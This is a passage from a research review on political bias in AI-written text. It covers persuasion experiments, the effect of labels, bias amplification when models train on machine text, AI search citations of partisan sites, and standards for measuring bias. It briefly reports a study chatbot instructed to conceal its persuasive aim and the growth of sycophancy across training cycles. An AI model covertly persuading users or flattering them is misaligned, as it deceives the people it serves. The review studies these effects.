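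Readers of the ordinary GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia. Readers of the deliberately liberal summaries averaged 3.67, and readers of the conservative ones averaged 3.36. The 0.1 difference between GPT-4o and Wikipedia is 0.14 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary. A randomly chosen GPT-4o reader would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups did not differ.

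This is some of the best evidence that an unintended bias in a finished text can change opinions, but it is weak. When the researchers analysed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the ordinary summaries had no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that there was no effect. The experiment also covered only two events, both left-wing protests. Every group read something, so the experiment shows that GPT-4o's readers ended up to the left of Wikipedia's readers. It doesn't show that the summaries moved them left of where they began.

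### Labels and warnings

Telling readers that a model wrote a biased text may do little to reduce any persuasive effect it has. Gallegos and colleagues told some participants that an expert AI model had written a message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Of those who received a label, 92% believed it, but the AI label changed the message's effect by only about 0.1 points compared with no label.

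Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got the same result with their persuasive chatbot. Support rose by 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent AI label and by 12.6 points among those who didn't. One explanation they suggest is that people learned nothing new from the label, since 98–99% of participants in every group knew they were talking with an AI. That can't explain the result for finished messages, because only 31% of the people who read an unlabelled message thought a model had written it. It seems more likely that an argument with evidence convinces people about equally well whoever wrote it.

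Labels do affect trust in news and belief in images. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes earlier research in which readers trusted news articles less when a label said AI had generated them, even though they rated the articles accurate and fair. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in the claim an image implied by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph serves as evidence that something happened and loses that value when people learn that a machine made it, whereas an argument for rent control doesn't depend on its author in the same way.

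General warnings about bias have not helped much. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Naaman said that his team warned participants, before or after they wrote, that the AI was biased, and "nothing helped". Science News describes a milder disclaimer, similar to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of the people who talked with a biased chatbot noticed the bias. It influenced them about as much as those who didn't notice, although the sample was too small to rule out that noticing gave some protection.

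One kind of disclosure did help. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. That group's opinions shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as without the disclosure. A model with an unintended bias has no such instructions to reveal, but a publisher could tell readers which way the model has leaned on the issue in audits. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest testing whether such information protects people.

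### From the experiment to public debate

In most of these experiments, people read one text or had one conversation and gave their opinion immediately afterwards. Most were paid for their attention, but participants in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues still typed nothing in 391 conversations. On the web, people can close the page. Participants may also guess what the researchers are looking for, and those in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out.

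The effects also fade. When Lin and colleagues tested chatbots instructed to persuade, about a third of the shift they measured remained more than a month later, which is unusually durable for political persuasion. The three main experiments on unintended bias did not measure how long their effects lasted.

Experiments also usually show people a single text, without the competing sources they would find in public debate. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* hints at how much this matters. Its participants read AI search results slanted for or against ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates. The slant strongly affected opinions, but less so among people who had already come across the system. Rent control and immigration are much more familiar topics, so a slanted article about them should change fewer readers' minds.

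### Could small effects add up?

A bias that barely changes each reader's views could still matter if it reaches enough people. Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". Karell, senior author on the history experiment, said in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that the modest effects it found could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts.

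A hypothetical calculation shows how many voters biased text would have to reach to change 20,000 votes. Suppose a state has 7 million voters, biased text changes the vote of 1% of its readers, and a third of those changes last until election day. If every voter read such text, about 23,000 votes would change, so it would have to reach 86% of voters to change 20,000. If repeated reading raised the lasting effect to 3% of readers, reaching 10% of voters would be enough. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether the effect grows with repeated exposure, which the political experiments have hardly tested.

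There is some evidence outside politics that the effect of a biased AI accumulates with repeated exposure. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants repeatedly judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and working with it made their own judgements more biased. This may not carry over to political opinions, because few people have firm convictions about how sad a set of faces looks. A tenth article on the same side of a political issue may add little to the first nine, or it may annoy the reader.

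The small effects must also point the same way. A slanted newspaper usually has a rival with the opposite slant that partly cancels its effect. If most models lean the same way on an issue, their effects would not cancel, and a small bias in each could matter more than a large bias in one newspaper.

Research on television shows that slanted media can change votes outside the laboratory. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), whom Fisher and colleagues cite, estimated that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 led 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. But Fox News was openly conservative and people could watch it for hours a day, while most machine-written pages expose readers to much less slanted content.

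### What a field study would have to show

A news site that puts machine-written summaries above its articles could run a convincing field study. It would randomly give half of its subscribers the model's usual summaries and the other half summaries that editors had balanced, and record who read them. Some weeks later, both groups would take an opinion survey with no visible connection to the site. The results would support the worry about unintended bias only if the groups' opinions differed in the direction of the model's slant, and still differed after people had read other sources.

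Such a study would have to be very large. If the effect of the history summaries, 0.14 standard deviations, faded to a third of that size, researchers would need about 7,200 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. If only one subscriber in ten read the summaries, the average effect across all subscribers would be ten times smaller, and detecting it would take a hundred times as many people, or about 720,000 per group. Potter and colleagues add that experiments on real voters raise ethical problems. The people running a site would find it hard to justify showing half of their readers summaries they know are slanted.

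Researchers could avoid that problem by using changes that happen anyway, such as a developer's update that shifts a model's leaning, or outlets starting to use models at different times. *Generative propaganda* used one such change, when DC Weekly, a site in a state-backed disinformation campaign, began to use AI tools. But the researchers used a survey experiment to test how persuasive the old and new articles were. A field study would have to follow the site's own readers and compare changes in their opinions with changes among similar people who read something else.

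## Testing whether bias passes to later models

A model's bias can outlast the model if its published text shapes later models. This could happen when developers train new models on web pages containing that text, or when chatbots look up those pages to answer questions.

Web pages shape a new model mainly in the first stage of its training. If most of the pages about rent control are critical of it, the model becomes more likely to complete a sentence about rent control with a criticism. The second stage can strengthen, weaken or reverse that tendency. Training takes months, and deleting the pages afterwards doesn't change the model.

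Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. A chatbot with web search adds the text of the pages it fetches to the model's input, so a slanted page can immediately affect answers, but only those for which the chatbot fetches it.

### Bias amplification and model collapse

Training models on the text of earlier models can cause bias amplification, in which a bias grows from each model to the next. It can also cause model collapse, a separate problem in which the models lose quality and variety.

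Model collapse begins with the loss of rare words and ideas. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 texts that a model writes. A sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of not containing the phrase, and a new model trained only on a sample without it will probably use it even less. After enough rounds of training each new model on the previous one's text, the models repeat a few common phrases.

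Bias can grow from one model to the next even if the writing stays fluent and varied. For example, each successive model could oppose rent control in a larger share of its articles. A model that collapses could also lose its bias along with its ability to write.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on biographies it had written itself. After each round, they measured gender bias as the gap between how well it recognised men's and women's professions. When the model completed the openings of human-written biographies, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in one round, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap score rose to 18.8 in two rounds, then fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model scored 24.6% on the knowledge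 test, about the same as guessing.

### A simplified formula for the feedback

A formula can show how the machine-written share of the training data affects the growth of a bias. It is a simplification, useful for seeing what matters and not for forecasting:

b(next) = (1 − m)h + m·b + a

Here *b* is the slant of the current model's text, *b(next)* is the slant of its successor's text, *h* is the slant of human text, and *m* is the machine-written share of the training data. The slant that each new model adds, for example through how its developer trains it to answer requests, is *a*. Slant could be the percentage of texts that favour the right minus the percentage that favour the left, so that zero means balance.

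The slant stops changing when *b(next)* equals *b*. Solving for that value gives the limit:

b = h + a/(1 − m)

Suppose human text is balanced (*h* = 0), the first model has no slant, and each later model adds 2 points.

| Machine-written share (*m*) | Slant after 1 new model | Slant after 10 new models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 20.0 | none |

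A share of 0.35 is close to recent estimates for newly published web pages. At that level, feedback makes the final slant about one and a half times as large as the slant each model adds. At a share of 0.9, the final slant is ten times as large as what each model adds. If *m* is 1, human text has no influence, and the slant grows by 2 points with every model until all the texts favour one side.

If models add no slant of their own (*a* = 0), an inherited bias fades whenever the training data includes human text. With *m* at 0.35 and balanced human text, a slant of 10 points shrinks to 3.5 in the next model, then 1.2, then 0.4. With no human text, the slant stays at 10 points.

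The formula leaves out a good deal. Real training data contains text from many companies' models, and developers filter it. People who read or write with biased models may also change how they write, which could change *h*. The experiments are mostly about *a*, that is, whether training on machine-written text adds slant and whether it keeps adding more as the slant grows.

### GPT-2 and political news

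*Bias Amplification*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), reports the most direct test with political text. They used GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019, and 1,518 American news articles from 2012 to 2018. Equal numbers of articles came from outlets that the ratings company AllSides classed as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning.

The researchers trained GPT-2 on these articles to produce generation 0. For every article, they gave this model the headline and each successive passage, had it continue each one for 64 tokens, and joined the continuations into a synthetic article. They trained generation 1 on the resulting 1,518 synthetic articles, used it to generate the training articles for generation 2, and so on up to generation 10. To measure slant, they trained a classifier on other articles from the same collection to predict whether an article came from a left-leaning,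 centrist or right-leaning outlet.

Before this training, the classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning, 47.9% as centrist and about 5% as left-leaning. After training on the balanced human articles, the right-leaning share rose to 53.7%. It kept rising over the synthetic rounds, reached 67.6% in generation 6 and then levelled off.

The first of those increases is less worrying than it seems, because the right's lead over the left stayed at about 42 points. The centrist share fell to about 35%, so the left-leaning share must also have risen, roughly doubling to about 11%. That lead grew only when the models began to learn from synthetic articles, and by generation 6 hardly any articles leaned left.

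The levelling-off also doesn't fit a constant *a*. Generation 0 produced 20 points more right-leaning articles than its balanced training data contained. If every generation had added 20 points, the share would have reached 94% in generation 2, but it rose by 14 points over six generations and then stopped rising.

The text changed over the generations, as one example from NBC News shows. The original article was about Donald Trump's difficulty in softening his position on immigration, and it used the term "undocumented immigrants". Generation 0 wrote "illegal immigrants" instead. Generation 4 repeatedly called the president "a man of action". By generation 10, much of the text just repeated the words "the president", yet the classifier still gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning. The researchers had trained the classifier on proper news articles, so its ratings of such text don't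 mean much. Part of the measured shift to the right could therefore be a by-product of collapse.

Perplexity, a common measure of quality, also failed here. It measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, and lower values usually indicate better writing. But perplexity fell over the generations as the articles got worse, because repetition is easy to predict.

#### The three countermeasures

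Wang and colleagues tried three ways to stop the deterioration:

- **Overfitting:** they trained each generation for five times as long, so that it would copy its training data more closely.
- **Preservation:** they mixed 10% of the real articles into every round.
- **Accumulation:** they kept all the earlier training data, including the human articles, and added each new synthetic set to it.

In the published version, Wang and colleagues conclude that bias amplification persists even when a countermeasure limits collapse. Their drafts differ on how well the countermeasures worked. In the first, *Bias Amplification* (2024), they called some of them "surprisingly effective". In a May 2025 draft, they reported that the right-leaning share ended at 41.9% with preservation and 42.7% with accumulation, both lower than GPT-2's share before any training. Overfitting, the third countermeasure, helped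 only in the early generations and made the text worse. But Holistic AI, where several of the researchers work, states in its own summary, also titled *Bias Amplification*, that none of the three stopped the bias from growing.

A second experiment in the May 2025 draft may explain the stricter conclusion. It started with 1,518 articles, all from centrist outlets. Preservation prevented collapse, but the centrist share of the output still rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations. The researchers count this as amplification because the share grew. But all the real articles they mixed in were centrist, so the model was moving towards its human training data, not past it. According to the formula, the share would rise even if the models added no slant of their own.

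#### Whether the two problems have separate causes

Wang and colleagues also looked for separate causes of bias and poor text quality inside the model. Across 66 trained versions of GPT-2, they compared changes in 9,216 neurons, the network's small computing units, with changes in bias and text quality. Changes in 3,243 neurons correlated with changes in bias, and changes in 1,033 correlated with changes in quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the 364 expected by chance if the groups were unrelated. This is consistent with the two problems being largely separate, but correlation can't establish which neurons cause either one.

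A statistical simulation supports the same idea. The researchers repeatedly fitted a curve to 100,000 values drawn from the previous curve, a sample large enough to make the loss of rare values negligible. An initial lean grew stronger in each round only when they gave extra weight to values that the previous curve had favoured. Bias can therefore grow without the sampling losses that drive collapse if training favours outputs a model already tends to produce. The simulation assumes that training does this, so tests on real models are needed to show whether it happens.

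Results from GPT-2 are weak evidence about current models. The version in this experiment has about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while many current models have hundreds of billions. Its developer also never trained it to follow instructions. The researchers chose such a small model because they had to train many versions of it.

### Newer models and other traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran similar loops with newer models in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The seven traits they studied included sycophancy, cynicism about human nature, superstitious optimism, and pessimism about Nvidia's shares, but none was political.

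The researchers first trained a model on a small set of examples that displayed the trait. They then had this model write new text, trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text, and repeated the cycle. A judge model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

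In one version of the experiment, which resembles training on web text, base models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, wrote free-form documents that their successors then trained on. The trait grew stronger in 12 of 270 trials (4.4%). In most of the others, it persisted or faded.

The rare cases of growth also depended on small details. With the largest model, two traits grew when each cycle used 30 documents, but not when it used 50. In another version, which used chat answers instead of documents, superstitious optimism grew from 24 starting examples but faded from 26. The researchers repeated some of the chat runs in which a trait had grown, changing only the random numbers. Superstitious optimism did not grow in any of its ten repeats, and sycophancy grew in five of ten. Models usually became less coherent as traits grew, and one of the superstitious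 models eventually replied almost entirely in emojis.

When each cycle used a few hundred examples or more, traits often stayed about as strong as they began, in some runs for 20 cycles. A political bias that behaved this way would not get worse, but it would last until human text or a developer's correction reduced it.

The exception was repeated preference training, in which a developer gives the model pairs of answers and trains it to make the preferred one more likely. Roe and colleagues' main version marked the newest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Traits grew reliably when each cycle continued from the previous model, and the text stayed fairly coherent, although sentences became much shorter. Nearly all the growth disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. A company that keeps updating the same chatbot on users' ratings could get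 a similar effect if those users consistently prefer answers that lean one way.

All these experiments used tiny amounts of text compared with what a real base model is trained on, and the researchers note that their findings may not carry over to training on that scale. They also scored each trait with only 12 questions.

### Political tweets that became more neutral

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, did use political text, and their loop was closer to what happens on the web. In each generation, they trained a fresh base model on posts from a growing pool of human posts and everything the earlier models had written. They added new human posts to the pool each time. They picked each base model from four small models with one to two billion parameters.

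The political test used tweets by US senators as the human posts, in five mixtures ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. A judge model rated the political lean of the generated tweets. Over successive generations of models, strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing tweets generally became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the shares of mildly partisan tweets hardly changed.

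When the human tweets leaned strongly to either side, the final models leaned less on average than the tweets did. When the tweets leaned moderately left, the models ended up further left, and when the tweets leaned moderately right, the models ended up on the left. This looks more like a pull towards a point somewhat left of neutral, wherever the human tweets started, than like the growth of an initial bias.

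Neutral tweets can also fail to represent a balanced debate. If strong arguments on both sides disappear, the average bias score can stay at zero while readers see fewer positions. Model collapse could have a similar effect because it removes unusual material first.

In separate experiments on the loss of quality and variety, Kovač and colleagues trained models on a mix of Wikipedia paragraphs, Reddit posts and tweets. How much each kind of text deteriorated depended almost entirely on the human text of the same kind. The researchers did not test whether political slant behaves the same way. If it does, large numbers of machine-written business pages would have little effect on how a later model writes about politics.

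### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Human text in later training data | Where each round starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, main run | None | Probably the previous model | Right-leaning share grew |
| Roe and colleagues, documents | None | Original base model | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
| Roe and colleagues, repeated preference training | None | Previous model | Traits grew |
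| Kovač and colleagues, tweets | Added in every round | Fresh base model | Tweets drifted towards neutrality |

The starting point matters in preference training, since growth nearly vanished when Roe and colleagues restarted each cycle from the original model. It may matter for GPT-2 too. Wang and colleagues describe training it "iteratively", which suggests that each round built on the last, but they don't say so explicitly. But restarting is not a reliable safeguard, because Proskurina and colleagues found that gender bias grew both when they continued from the previous model and when they restarted.

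The origin of the bias could explain that. Roe and colleagues planted their traits with a few examples, so a fresh copy of the original model doesn't have the trait and can only pick it up from the text. But GPT-2 already leaned away from the left, and base models associate some professions with men or women. Every fresh copy has such a bias from the start, which adds to whatever the synthetic text passes on. In the formula, this would make *a* larger than zero.

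Wang and colleagues had GPT-2 always pick the most probable next token, which probably also contributed. Suppose a model gives "illegal immigrants" a probability of 55% and "undocumented immigrants" 45%. If it always picks the likelier term, the next model trains on text that never includes "undocumented immigrants". If it picks at random according to those probabilities, the next model's training text has a split close to 55–45. Chatbots usually pick at random in this way, so their text should preserve more of the less common wording than GPT-2's did in this experiment.

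Fresh human text is another likely reason the political tweets did not become steadily more partisan. In the May 2025 draft, preservation lowered GPT-2's right-leaning share even with only a 10% share of real articles. To find out how much each difference matters, researchers would have to vary the starting point, the choice of words and the amount of human text separately, using one current model and one set of political articles.

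### Training the same model on Wikipedia or Grokipedia

The loops test whether a bias grows over many generations. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested a single step, whether a current model's political behaviour changes with the slant of the text it learns from. They took 52,304 articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that the company xAI produces with its model Grok. Other researchers have found Grokipedia to be to the right of Wikipedia. Elbouanani's team trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions, and did the same with the larger Qwen3-32B.

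Each trained model then debated simulated users with left-wing or right-wing values for five turns, and judge models recorded whether the trained model accepted the user's argument. The 8B model trained on Wikipedia accepted left-wing users' arguments more often than right-wing users', by 13.1 percentage points. The copy trained on Grokipedia accepted right-wing users' arguments very slightly more often, by 1.2 points. For the 32B model, the gap in favor of left-wing users was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 points after training on Grokipedia.

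This is good evidence that the choice of training text can change a model's political behaviour, because the researchers kept the model and the debates the same. It is less clear which property of the text was responsible, because Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia both in slant and in being machine-written. Training a third copy of the model on neutral machine-written versions of the same articles would help to separate the two effects.

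The experiment also measured how models respond to users' arguments, and a model that accepts more right-wing arguments won't necessarily write more right-wing articles. The models' exposure to political articles was also unusually concentrated, because they learned from a large block of them after their main training, whereas a base model's training data mixes such articles with vast amounts of other text. Elbouanani and colleagues ran only one round, so they could not observe whether the effect would grow.

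### What AI search engines cite

A chatbot that retrieves web pages can repeat a page's slant without having learned it in training. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) examined how often AI search engines cite machine-written pages. They submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the web pages that ordinary users see. The answers cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers were able to extract text from 19,154 of them, which they ran through the Pangram detector.

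About 16% of the checkable sources were machine-written. The share was highest for Copilot, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). The true shares may be higher, because the detector, Pangram, missed 31.4% of 105 test articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. If it missed the same share of machine-written pages among the cited sources and raised almost no false alarms, the overall share would be about 23%. Some of the 105 articles may have been written by people, though, in which case Pangram missed a smaller share.

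Developers could not solve this by blocking a few large sites. The 25 sites that the engines cited most often, including Wikipedia and government sites, supplied only 2.9% of the machine-written sources. The rest came from many other sites, and the engines cited most sites in the study only once or twice.

Allaham and Diakopoulos did not measure the slant of the sources or of the answers. A machine-written page about tariffs may be less partisan than a human-written one. If the feedback formula also applied to retrieval, a machine-written share of 16% would make the final slant only about 1.2 times the slant each model adds. Slant that comes directly from partisan pages is probably the more immediate problem.

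Before the 2026 midterm elections, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether chatbots cite partisan websites that pose as independent local news outlets. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results from a *Politico Magazine* article by two NewsGuard analysts. They chose 12 such sites, six on each side, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that the sites had recently covered. The chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2% of 168 responses. Only one response identified the source as partisan.

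NewsGuard built its questions around these sites' own coverage, so the rate for ordinary political questions is probably much lower than 48.2%. The ranking of the chatbots is also uncertain. ChatGPT cited the sites most often (70.8%) and Grok least often (29.2%), but the percentages imply only 24 responses for each chatbot. With so few, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points.

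The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of responses and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. According to the analysts, this may have more to do with left-leaning sites publishing much more often than with any bias in the chatbots. That would still matter to users, since a campaign could influence chatbots' answers just by publishing more. An auditor could separate the two explanations by giving a chatbot equal numbers of comparable left- and right-leaning pages and counting how many of each it cites.

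An audit of citations also needs to compare them with ordinary search results, because users might have found the same pages there. NPR and NewsGuard made this comparison in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results linked to them. The share of chatbot answers that repeated or failed to challenge false claims was smaller than the share of searches whose first page of results contained only false information. NewsGuard's results for the partisan local sites, as Slashdot quotes them, don't include a comparison with search.

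An auditor also can't tell from a citation how much a page influenced the answer. A chatbot may cite a partisan site for a candidate's date of birth but take its account of the candidate's policies from somewhere else. The clearest cases are the 7.7% of responses that cited only partisan sites in their text. Even in these cases, the auditor would have to compare the answer with one the same chatbot gives when it can't access those sites.

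## Choosing a standard to measure bias against

To call a text or model biased, an auditor needs a standard, a description of what an unbiased result would look like. Researchers use at least six standards, and the same article can pass some and fail others.

### One article on a carbon tax

A carbon tax raises the price of each fuel according to how much carbon dioxide it releases. In the United States, the left tends to support it and the right to oppose it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short article on whether the country should have one, and the chatbot writes ten paragraphs. The first says, correctly, that burning fossil fuels is warming the climate. Four explain that the tax would cut emissions and that the government could return the money to households. Another four explain that it would raise petrol and heating bills, especially in rural areas, and could drive factories abroad.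 The last paragraph concludes that the tax is worth its costs.

An auditor might get these results, in which all the findings are invented:

| Standard | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment under mirrored prompts | On request, the chatbot argues equally well for and against the tax | Pass |
| Balance within the text | Each side gets four paragraphs, but the article ends by taking a side | Fail |
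| Distance from party positions | The conclusion matches one main party's programme | Fail |
| Match with public opinion | 55% of the public supports the tax | Pass |
| Readers on both sides find it fair | 80% of supporters and 35% of opponents call it fair | Fail |
| Agreement with established fact | All the factual claims are correct | Pass |

Without its last paragraph, the article would pass a test of balance and probably seem fairer to opponents. If the chatbot also gave people who deny global warming as much space as climate scientists, the article might look even more balanced, but it would fail a test of factual accuracy. An auditor who picks her standard after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict, so she should choose it beforehand and explain the choice.

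### Equal treatment under mirrored prompts

Mirrored prompts are two requests that differ only in the political side, such as one to argue for a carbon tax and one to argue against it. The auditor compares how the model treats the two sides, so she doesn't need to know the right answer about the tax.

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote for or against real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, first with no party named and then with each motion attributed to every party in turn. Their index is the percentage of motions a model supports with a party's name attached, minus the percentage it supports without one. If a model backed 60% of motions without a name and 45% when they were attributed to the far-right party Vox, its index for Vox would be −15. The actual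 scores were most consistently negative for right-wing parties, and GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern strongly in all three countries. The motions were the same each time, so the names must have caused the change. However, all the models in this study are now old.

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) swapped countries instead of parties. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country commits a war crime or other crime against another, then exchanged attacker and victim. A judge model scored the differences between the two answers from 0 to 15, based on features such as loaded wording and who gets the blame. All seven models scored above zero even for fictional countries, because two long answers always differ somewhat. Scores were 0.50 to 2.11 points higher for countries in conflict or political tension than for fictional or uncontested ones, and this gap is the evidence of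 bias. Without such a comparison, an auditor would mistake ordinary inconsistency for bias.

A model can also treat both sides equally by being unhelpful to both. GPT-OSS-120B scored as the most even-handed model in that study, partly because it often refused both versions of a request. Auditors should therefore report refusals separately.

A more basic difficulty is that swapping names doesn't always produce an equivalent request. Real countries have histories, which can make one version of a scenario less plausible than the other. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the pairs involving conflict or tension. Some of those rejections may reflect prejudice and others judgements of plausibility. Similarly, a request for evidence that fossil fuels warm the climate can be reversed to ask for evidence that they don't, but a model that answered both with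 equal confidence would be wrong in one of its answers.

### Balance within a text

Balance is the natural standard for news reports and encyclopedia entries, and an auditor can score them for it without access to the model. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) defines neutrality with eight requirements, including that an article present all significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally, separate facts from opinions and not exaggerate fringe views. The researchers included this definition in their instructions to the models that rated the articles. When they removed it for a sample of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. Either the models already applied a similar standard or they made little use of the definition, so an auditor who writes her own should check that it affects the scores.

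*Polistemics* (2026), which tests how models report political texts, uses narrower questions. It checks whether a model praises a party's stance, criticises it, adds charged language, softens the party's rhetoric or presents its views as fact. Softening is easy to overlook because the result can sound neutral. For example, a summary misreports a party if it changes a promise to "scrap the carbon tax scam" into a promise to "review climate taxation".

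Balance is the wrong standard when the user wants one side. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) and *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI answers about the news, both sort requests by type before judging the answers. Writing a speech in favour of a carbon tax is neutral if the user asked for one, and refusing is a failure. If the question contains a false premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting. Only a question of values calls for both sides. The carbon tax article would pass if the user had asked for an opinion piece in favour. Auditors of published text rarely know what the user asked for, so they usually can't apply this rule.

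An auditor who wants views covered "proportionally" also has to choose an outside reference, such as expert or public opinion. Economists tend to favour carbon taxes more than voters do, so an article that allots space in proportion to expert opinion would differ from one that allots it in proportion to public opinion.

### Party positions and parliamentary votes

Many researchers give models voting-advice quizzes to compare them with political parties. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which matches people's answers with parties' positions. The models were closer to left-leaning parties, especially the larger models, and the language of the questions affected the results. But such quizzes contain only a few dozen statements, which editors select.

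Parliamentary votes provide far more material. Chen and colleagues collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, to exclude persuasive introductions, and compared the models' votes with the parties' votes.

The researchers compared the models with political parties in two ways. First, they measured how often each model voted the same way as each party. In all three countries, the models voted most like left-wing and green parties and least like those on the right. Second, they used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties on an economic left–right scale and on a cultural scale from liberal to traditional. They fitted a formula that predicts a party's place on these scales from its votes, and applied it to the models' votes.

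The second method made the models look more moderate. On 0-to-10 scales in the Netherlands, they scored about 4 to 6 on economic issues and 5 to 6 on cultural ones. The Dutch progressive parties scored 1 to 2 on the cultural scale. The same votes can therefore support either the claim that models are closest to the left or the claim that they are near the centre.

Simple agreement is also a weak measure because a model that tends to answer "for" will resemble whichever parties support the most motions, whatever the motions propose. An auditor should compare how often the model and each party vote in favour. A forced vote also doesn't show what the model would write in an article, where it can present both sides.

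The middle of a parliament is an odd zero point for measuring bias, since it can move with each election. If a new right-wing party won seats, a model could be rated more left-wing without changing at all.

### The public and the readers

An auditor can instead compare a model's positions with opinion polls, as Röttger and colleagues did with voter data for 20 issues. In a democracy, the public arguably has a better claim to define the centre than party leaders do. But majorities can be wrong about facts, and it's unclear what would count as a match. If 55% of people support a carbon tax, a matching model could favour it in every article, in 55% of articles, or mildly in each one.

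Asking readers whether a text is fair avoids some of these problems. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Many Democrats agreed, which makes it harder to attribute the perceived slant to Republicans' own views alone. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted.

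*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines an answer as neutral if people on both sides of an issue approve of it at similarly high rates. The researchers tested 20 divisive American issues that are about values. On each, at least one AI answer won high approval from both sides, usually one that presented both positions.

But readers may not notice a missing argument, and both sides may like an answer that is vague or wrong. In the study by Westwood and colleagues, telling models to be neutral also made their answers more ambivalent, which doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether carbon taxes reduce emissions.

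### Does accuracy make models lean left?

Agreement with established fact seems the safest standard, because evidence can settle whether a text meets it. But it applies only to a text's factual claims, so a slanted article can still pass. It also raises the possibility that a measured left lean partly reflects accuracy. If one party disputes scientific findings more often than the other, a truthful model will contradict that party more often.

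Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training for truth produces a political lean. They used reward models, which score possible answers so that a developer can train a chatbot to prefer the high-scoring ones. They trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements about subjects such as science, people and places, after removing the little political content they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average.

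The results for individual topics don't fit well with the explanation that truth leans left. Accuracy should matter most on climate change, where the political dispute is partly about science. Scientific facts can't show that unions are good or that the death penalty is right. Yet the paper's regression results imply that the lean to the left was about three and a half times as large on labour unions as on climate change, and right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

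The researchers also tested whether superficial features of the wording could explain the lean, and found that they could for only one of the four collections. The cause remains unknown, but the underlying base models may have already learned to associate the style of reliable sources with left-leaning positions. The results give no basis for predicting which way such a model would lean on a carbon tax, which is both a climate policy and a tax.

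Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a left lean is a predictable result of good training, and that removing it would make models worse. Developers train models to be honest, which conflicts with claims that are more common on the far right, such as the denial of climate change. They also train models to avoid harm and treat people fairly, which are values that liberals emphasise, but give no comparable weight to loyalty, authority or the sacred, which matter more to conservatives.

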